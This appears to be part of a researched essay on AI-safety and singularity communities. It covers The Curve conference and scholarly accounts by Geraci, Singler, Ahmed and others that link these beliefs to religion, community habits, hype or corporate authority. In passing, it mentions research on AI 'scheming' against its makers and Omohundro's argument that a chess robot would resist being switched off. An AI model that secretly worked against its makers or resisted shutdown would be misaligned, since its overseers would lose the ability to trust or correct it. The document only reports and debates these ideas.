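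There is less evidence that the conference affected funding. At the 2025 meeting, the head of Manifund, which co-hosted it, gave a talk on how to spend a hundred times more on AI safety. Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025) estimates that the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI and hundreds of millions on making it safe. It predicts that billions in Anthropic and OpenAI shares would soon be available for safety work, but that money would come from the companies' growth, not the conference. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), was on the 2026 list, but no known grant traces back to the conference.

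In 2025, the policy idea discussed most in private was a bargain over federal law. Safety advocates would get national rules for the most powerful models, and accelerationists would get a law overriding the states' AI rules. Leicht met few people who would have refused it but found a good deal of distrust. Congress had not passed such a bargain by the next meeting, and that week the Speaker of the House still hoped that any guardrails would be voluntary.

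Leicht gives The Curve credit for one smaller thing. Weeks after the 2025 meeting, Krishnan asked for more conversations between people who expect fast progress and sceptics such as Kapoor. The Curve had already hosted such a session at Lighthaven, and Krishnan's request suggests he may not have heard about it.

Khanna's bill is the easiest case to rule out, because he did not get the idea at the conference. Ro Khanna, the congressman for Silicon Valley, called at the 2026 meeting for a temporary ban on recursive self-improvement, in a session Pariser did not attend. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* reports that he had announced the bill on the Monday before. The bill would also create a federal agency, place independent auditors inside the labs, and make it a crime to disable safeguards. *'Civilizational extinction risk'*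 (Stan, 2026) discussed the bill before Khanna reached Berkeley, though he may have met some of its future supporters there.

The remaining claims come from guests the organisers asked for reflections. Randi Weingarten, the president of the teachers' union, says in Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve* (2025) that people from AI companies and elsewhere gave her dozens of concrete ideas, and that she hoped to use some of them in training for members. Clark noticed that AI safety researchers and the hard right had similar fears, and thought they might form a coalition. Weingarten and Clark were both describing plans. The conference volunteer guessed that the event's greatest effect came from people in opposing camps getting to know each other, which is plausible, but that kind of effect leaves no record.

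Guests agreed more in 2026 than in 2025 on wanting to slow AI down. But the Hugging Face attack happened between the two meetings and also alarmed many people who have never been to Lighthaven, so the conference may not have caused the shift.

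## How scholars explain these communities, and the replies

Scholars of religion, anthropologists and sociologists have tried to explain why some people expect human-level machine intelligence and why others listen to them. Most worked from books, essays and online forums, and few studied a conference. Some trace the expectation to religion or to the habits of a close-knit community. Others point to the money that hype attracts, or to the authority of the companies that build AI.

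### Salvation without God

Geraci overstated the influence of futurists on nanotechnology funding, but he has a better case about where their ideas came from. In ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, such as the Book of Revelation, good people suffer in a corrupt world, but God will soon defeat evil and set up a new kingdom where the saved live for ever in glorified bodies. Geraci finds the same plot in the books of Hans Moravec and Kurzweil. In their books, the problem is the human body, which learns slowly, forgets quickly, and soon dies. Evolution, continued by technology, takes God's place and will inevitably solve this problem. People will copy their minds into machines, live for ever in virtual worlds, and help turn the universe into a vast thinking computer.

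His best evidence is that Moravec and Kurzweil both expect future machines to simulate dead people so accurately that those people will in effect live again. Forecasts of computing power don't imply this, whereas Christians have hoped for the resurrection of the dead for two thousand years. Kurzweil also called his work a "spiritual quest" and wrote about the need for a new religion.

Geraci adds a comparison with Japan. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers offered flowers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots, like everything else, have the Buddha-nature. Japanese writers could therefore welcome robots as part of the existing world, without expecting them to bring a new one. Geraci grants that this comparison needs considerably more data.

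Geraci's argument is weakest where it infers descent from resemblance. He says that these beliefs result from Jewish and Christian apocalypticism, but his article does not trace how Moravec or Kurzweil came by them. Anyone who fears death and trusts technology might arrive at a similar story independently. His conclusion also depends on which books he chose. Good, who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, promised nobody eternal life, and Vinge thought humanity might die out. Even among the writers Geraci discusses, the engineer Kevin Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

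The books' reach is also unclear. In a survey that Geraci advertised on robotics websites, 30 per cent of enthusiasts had read at least one of them. But at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told Geraci they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims.

The anthropologist Abou Farman, cited earlier on the Extropians, did fieldwork among people who hope to live indefinitely by technical means, including cryonics. In his 2020 book *On Not Dying*, he argues instead that their hopes come from secular thought itself. In his account, secular people do not believe in a soul, an afterlife or a cosmic purpose, yet still value the individual and an open future. Believers in technological immortality try to escape this tension by treating a person as information, which could outlast the body and join a universe that is becoming intelligent.

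Farman's account explains more easily than Geraci's why nearly all these people are atheists. It also fits the man in his sixties who asked Kurzweil at the 2012 Singularity Summit whether the two of them would "make it". It does not easily explain who attends, because millions of secular people live with the same tension and never consider having themselves frozen. It also explains little about the AGI conference series, where most papers were about software designs.

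Beth Singler, another anthropologist, is unusual in having studied a conference. In March 2016 she attended a philosophical society's two-day meeting at a British university, but she has not named the society or the university. About 50 to 60 people came on the second day, roughly four men to every woman. One speaker argued for "phasing out suffering" by using technology to make people happier from birth. When Singler suggested that the society's search for the ultimate ground of goodness sounded like talk about God, members strongly denied it.

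She set this hopeful meeting beside an episode of despair on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded. In 2010 a member called Roko imagined a superintelligence whose goal was to do as much good as possible. Such a machine would have a reason to punish everybody who knew it might exist but had not helped build it, since the threat would make people build it sooner. It could even punish the dead, by simulating them. On this reasoning, reading the argument put the reader in danger. Yudkowsky banned the topic and said the original post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers.

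The members' own reactions are Singler's strongest evidence. Some compared the argument to Pascal's wager, which says it is prudent to believe in God because the possible loss from not believing is infinite. Others said they had heard it in Sunday school. In a 2016 survey of the forum, 84 per cent of respondents held no religious views, but only 30 per cent came from families without religion. So most had probably met religious ideas at home, as Geraci's explanation requires. But the same is true of most groups of Americans, so it doesn't explain why these people in particular took up the idea.

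Singler attributes both hope and despair to anxiety. She counts hope as a form of anxiety because it implies discontent with the present. This makes her theory hard to test, since it would cover almost any strong view of the future. Her fieldwork also contains a small piece of evidence against it. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol during the meeting, and one speaker was pleased because he had won a bet with another academic about when that would happen.

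### How a community decides what it knows

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton published a study of the "epistemic culture" of AI safety, meaning the shared habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AGI have merged into a single community, and that four activities hold it together:

- It builds itself online, through web forums and career advice.
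- It makes forecasts about AI.
- It produces its own research papers.
- It runs prize competitions.

One explanation begins with an imaginary student who worries about the ethics of computing. She joins a campus group that reads *Superintelligence*, follows the debates on the forums, takes a job building language models, and reads safety papers that other members post. She never has to leave the community to find out what to believe, whom to work for or how well she is doing.

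The strongest evidence is how widely the members and their money have spread. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried funded many of the community's organisations, publications and researchers through his FTX Future Fund. His exchange went bankrupt that year and the fund dissolved, but the community carried on, and its members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations.

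Ahmed and her colleagues deliberately left out parallel communities, including researchers who study harms AI is already causing, and this weakens their account. Every academic field has its own training, journals and prizes, and newcomers to economics or physics are also taught by people who agree with each other. Without a comparison, readers can't tell whether the AI safety community's habits are unusually closed or just recent.

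Conferences are missing from the list, although people at the meetings described in earlier sections did much of what is on it. The AGI conference gives prizes, for example, and pollsters collected forecasts there. One reason for the omission is probably that forum posts, papers and prize rules are public and stay online, whereas most of what matters at a conference is talk, which organisers have often promised not to attribute. Conferences also happen once a year, while the forums run continuously, and by the time of the study a student could join without travelling.

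The omission is therefore weak evidence that conferences had become unimportant, but it is a reason not to treat them as the centre of the community. The Extropians already had a busy email list in the 1990s, and Tallinn found Yudkowsky by reading his essays. Meetings seem to matter more for introductions and funding, as at the 2010 Summit and in Puerto Rico, than for teaching people what to believe.

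Fieldwork could fill the gap. Princeton's centre for information technology policy (CITP) announced a talk by Ahmed on a second study, about the daily work of people who try to make AI follow human aims. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview for 80,000 Hours, a career advice group, the journalist Jasmine Sun goes to AI industry parties and conferences and interviews people off the record. Sun met a man who thought AI systems might deserve the future more than humans do. She does not think this belief is common inside the AI labs, but her interviews are off the record, so nobody else can use them to count how many people hold it.

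The argument that these habits are harmful comes from journalism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who train, fund, employ, publish and often live with one another. Since January 2024, Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI. Most of the researchers are in the Bay Area or London, and much of their work appears first on LessWrong.

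The article gives two examples of the harm this can do. The first is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, which many young researchers have gone into. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks this emphasis is misguided and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the funders around them. Specialists in language processing complain that the newcomers ignore the established conferences and keep reinventing known methods. The second is research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its makers. A group of researchers warned that these studies might repeat the mistakes of the scientists who taught apes sign language fifty years ago and read too much into the signs.

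The researchers have reasons to avoid peer review. It is slow, and some reviewers now hand the job to ChatGPT. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, said that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. A journal article looks like a waste of time to someone who expects human-level machines in two years. The belief in short timelines then becomes a reason to skip the outside scrutiny that might correct it.

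### Deep hype

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that AGI attracts "deep hype", which lasts longer than the ordinary kind. Ordinary hype rises quickly around a new product and collapses when the product disappoints. AGI's promoters promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can show in the present that they have failed. The theory extends van Lente's account of expectations to promises whose deadline never quite arrives.

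He studied public statements and documents by leading figures in AI and grouped what they leave open into nine uncertainties. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it would be used for, when it will come, and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, international relations, human survival and ethics. He thinks vagueness about each one helps people raise money. Because nobody has settled what AGI is, an investor, a soldier and a doctor can each imagine the version they want.

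The best evidence is about definitions and money. OpenAI's charter defined AGI by economically valuable work, but according to a report he cites, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to treat it as achieved once it had earned at least $100 billion in profit. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, which he describes as the largest single round for a private start-up, to pursue a goal that researchers still define in different ways. Altman also backs Worldcoin, a business that offers to identify people and include them in an economy transformed by AI, so Altman has an interest in both the problem and the solution.

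Belsunces Gonçalves argues less convincingly that AGI is a fiction because "it is not technically feasible". Earlier in the paper he calls its feasibility a matter of strong controversy and cites researchers who think language models have already achieved it. If there is no agreed definition of AGI, nobody can justifiably call it impossible either. He also places the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training six days after a Senate hearing that actually took place in May. The error matters a little because he uses the two events to show how warnings from different groups build on each other.

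He writes of an "ever-receding" horizon, which implies that the expected wait for human-level AI stays about the same as the years pass. The older forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala collected mostly fit this description. AI Impacts' more recent surveys fit it less well, since the expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years in the first survey to about 18 in the latest. Some of his own examples are also specific enough to be tested. He cites Shane Legg's 2011 estimate of an even chance of AGI by 2028, a date that is now close.

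The theory also treats Marc Andreessen, an investor who opposes nearly all regulation of AI, and Yudkowsky, who wants to shut development down, as sources of the same hype, because both hope and fear attract attention. There is some truth in this, since Musk gave $10 million to make AI safe and later founded an AI company. But if optimism, alarm and calls for a ban all count as promotion, it is hard to see what would count as a sincere warning.

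### Who may speak for the future

In autumn 2024 the heads of two rival companies published essays about the world AI would bring. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* is about a thousand words long, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* about ten thousand. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compared them closely and found the same structure in both.

He uses two ideas from the study of science and society. A "sociotechnical imaginary" is a vision of a desirable future that many people share and that institutions uphold and perform in public. Scholars developed the idea by studying government projects such as the American "Atoms for Peace" programme, which promoted nuclear power. A "vanguard vision" comes earlier, when the people closest to a technology describe the future in speeches, essays and demonstrations, and claim the right to say which futures are possible and desirable. Other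 people may or may not come to share that vision.

Barkett identifies four moves that the two essays share:

- The writer disowns the role of prophet and then prophesies.
- He presents AI as the next stage of history, so that the decisions of particular companies and investors drop out of sight.
- He admits risks but never lets them change the conclusion.
- He makes his company seem indispensable without mentioning that it is a business.

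Amodei gives the clearest example. He says he dislikes it when leaders of AI companies talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", which is close to Geraci's complaint. He then predicts the defeat of most diseases, a doubled human lifespan, and the lasting victory of liberal democracy. Altman treats the history of AI as a natural process in which humanity learned to "melt sand" and ended up with thinking machines.

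Barkett argues that rivals have every reason to sound different, so the similarity between Altman's and Amodei's essays must come partly from the position their companies share. This is his strongest argument, but it is also the most open to objection because it assumes the two men are reasonably independent. Amodei worked at OpenAI before he founded Anthropic, and both men were at Asilomar in 2017, so their essays could be similar because they learned the same ideas. Barkett concedes that imitation and market pressure may explain part of the similarity, but he has no contrasting essay from a comparable company. He also acknowledges that he has no evidence about readers.

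This reading is also open to some doubt. If it treats both boasting and disclaiming boasts as claims to authority, it can't be proved wrong. Barkett proposes a sensible test: whether the disclaimer narrows the claims that follow. But Amodei lists five things that would slow a very intelligent machine down, including the speed of experiments and the need for data. His main estimate is that AI would bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, although he is open to much more. That is a large claim, but the limits do seem to have made it smaller.

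Barkett's approach is useful for comparing conferences across time. He notes that people take a claim seriously from the head of a company that they would ignore from an anonymous blogger. At a San Jose hotel in 2001, Kurzweil told the Extropians that human intelligence would expand vastly, and Congress took no notice. In 2026 members of Congress came to Berkeley to hear about machines that improve themselves. The ideas had changed much less than the speakers, who now controlled billions of dollars' worth of computers.

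### What the replies answer

The most common reply to these explanations is that the origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true. Johannes Kepler was looking for God's plan in the movements of the planets when he correctly found that they move in ellipses. The reply is correct, but most of these scholars had already accepted it. Geraci says the promises matter "whether or not they are plausible". Singler warns that judging prophecies by whether they come true misses the criticism of present society they contain. Barkett objects to Altman's and Amodei's visions standing in for public debate, but writes that his point is not that the two men are wrong about AGI.

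The origins of a belief do affect how much to trust a believer's word. If someone would have believed in the singularity regardless of the evidence, because it offers an escape from death, their belief is not evidence for it. The same is true of a room full of such people, and this selection effect distorts conference polls. Good's argument about machines that design machines is unaffected, because anyone can examine it without trusting Good.

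The reply has more force against writers who do dispute the forecasts. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, combines the religious, commercial and political criticisms and also argues that the forecasts are baseless. He doubts that the mind is a kind of computation, which is a serious and unsettled question. His other objections are weaker. He says Bostrom never explains how superintelligence would come about, but Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a chapter on the possible paths to it. He also sees no reason why a program with a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate purpose. Omohundro's argument doesn't require that, since his chess robot resists being switched off even though its goal is only to play chess.

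Progress in AI, such as the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026, is the best answer to Belsunces Gonçalves, who says that deep hype often continues without delivering tangible results. Someone who predicted in 2010 that machines would soon converse, write programs and do research mathematics was closer to the truth than most of their critics. But nobody has copied a human mind or come close to simulating a dead person, which are the futurists' promises that Geraci found most religious.

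Faster progress also strengthens the arguments about power, since it would hardly matter who described AGI if it were impossible. UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* presents her main question as who gets to define what AI is and what it is for. She argues that familiar stories about AI help determine which research governments fund and how policymakers imagine the future. Even accurate forecasts can have this effect.

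Defenders also say that the people who came early came because they knew more. Legg, for example, expected human-level AI in the 2020s long before that was respectable, and then helped build the company whose program won at Go. But people remember Legg because he succeeded, while Goertzel's nine-year plan from 2007 came to nothing. The language researchers who complained to Transformer's reporter are also experts, and they say the newcomers have not read their work.

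Finally, the community publishes criticism of itself. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the foundation whose influence the article describes. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews from the research group FAR.AI, the interviewer warns that everyone he spoke to already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. A handful told him that the interview project was a mistake, because people in AI safety spend too long theorising about how their work will help.

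This answers the charge that the community silences doubt. It is a weaker answer to Ahmed and her colleagues, because insiders tend to criticise how the work is done and seldom question whether the danger is real. The interviewer's warning supports this, since none of his respondents rejected the premise. Even an organisation that criticises itself honestly can have far more influence on lawmakers than the people it leaves out.

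### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The explanations are compatible. Religion might explain what people hope for, community habits why the belief lasts, and money or corporate position who hears about it. Each still makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited religion | Engineers from apocalyptic religious traditions hold these beliefs more often than similar engineers without them | Equally informed engineers in Japan or India hold them just as often |
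| Community habits | Outside reviewers who don't know the authors reject papers that insiders accept | Outsiders who study the evidence reach similar conclusions |
| Deep hype | Dates move when companies need money, and leaders are less confident in private | Private and public forecasts agree, and dates move when results come in |
| Corporate authority | People change how they describe the future when they join or leave a lab | They describe it the same way before, during and after |

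Some of this evidence already exists. In May 2015 Altman told Musk in a private email that probably nobody could stop humanity from developing AI. He had published similar views that spring, so he seems to have believed them. That counts against treating the promise as a sales trick, though a founder can believe a promise and also profit from it. Companies' private forecasts from before and after each funding round would be a much better test, and the court case between Musk and Altman shows that such documents can become public.

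Daniel Kokotajlo's case helps test the role of corporate authority. He published *AI 2027*, one of the most dramatic forecasts, after he left OpenAI, so his belief in rapid progress did not depend on his job. But his scenario treats the race between companies as a danger, whereas Altman and Amodei each make a company like their own seem necessary. This is only one case, but it suggests that working at a lab affects people's views on who should be in charge more than it affects their forecasts.

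The guests at The Curve are hard to fit into the religious explanation. They expect enormous change soon, but the published accounts of their sessions are about computer code, regulation and China, and include almost nothing about immortality. If a survey found that few of them had ever hoped for immortality, religion might explain Kurzweil's audience but not the guests at The Curve.

If Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 fails, the response will be another test of these explanations. Singler mentions the Millerites, American Christians who expected Christ to return in the 1840s. When he did not, the movement split, and some parts collapsed while others kept the faith in a new form. Believers in the singularity may also choose a new date, but that alone would not show whether religion or hype is the better explanation, since both predict it. It would be more informative to see whether people hoping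 to live forever or people with shares to sell choose a new date first.
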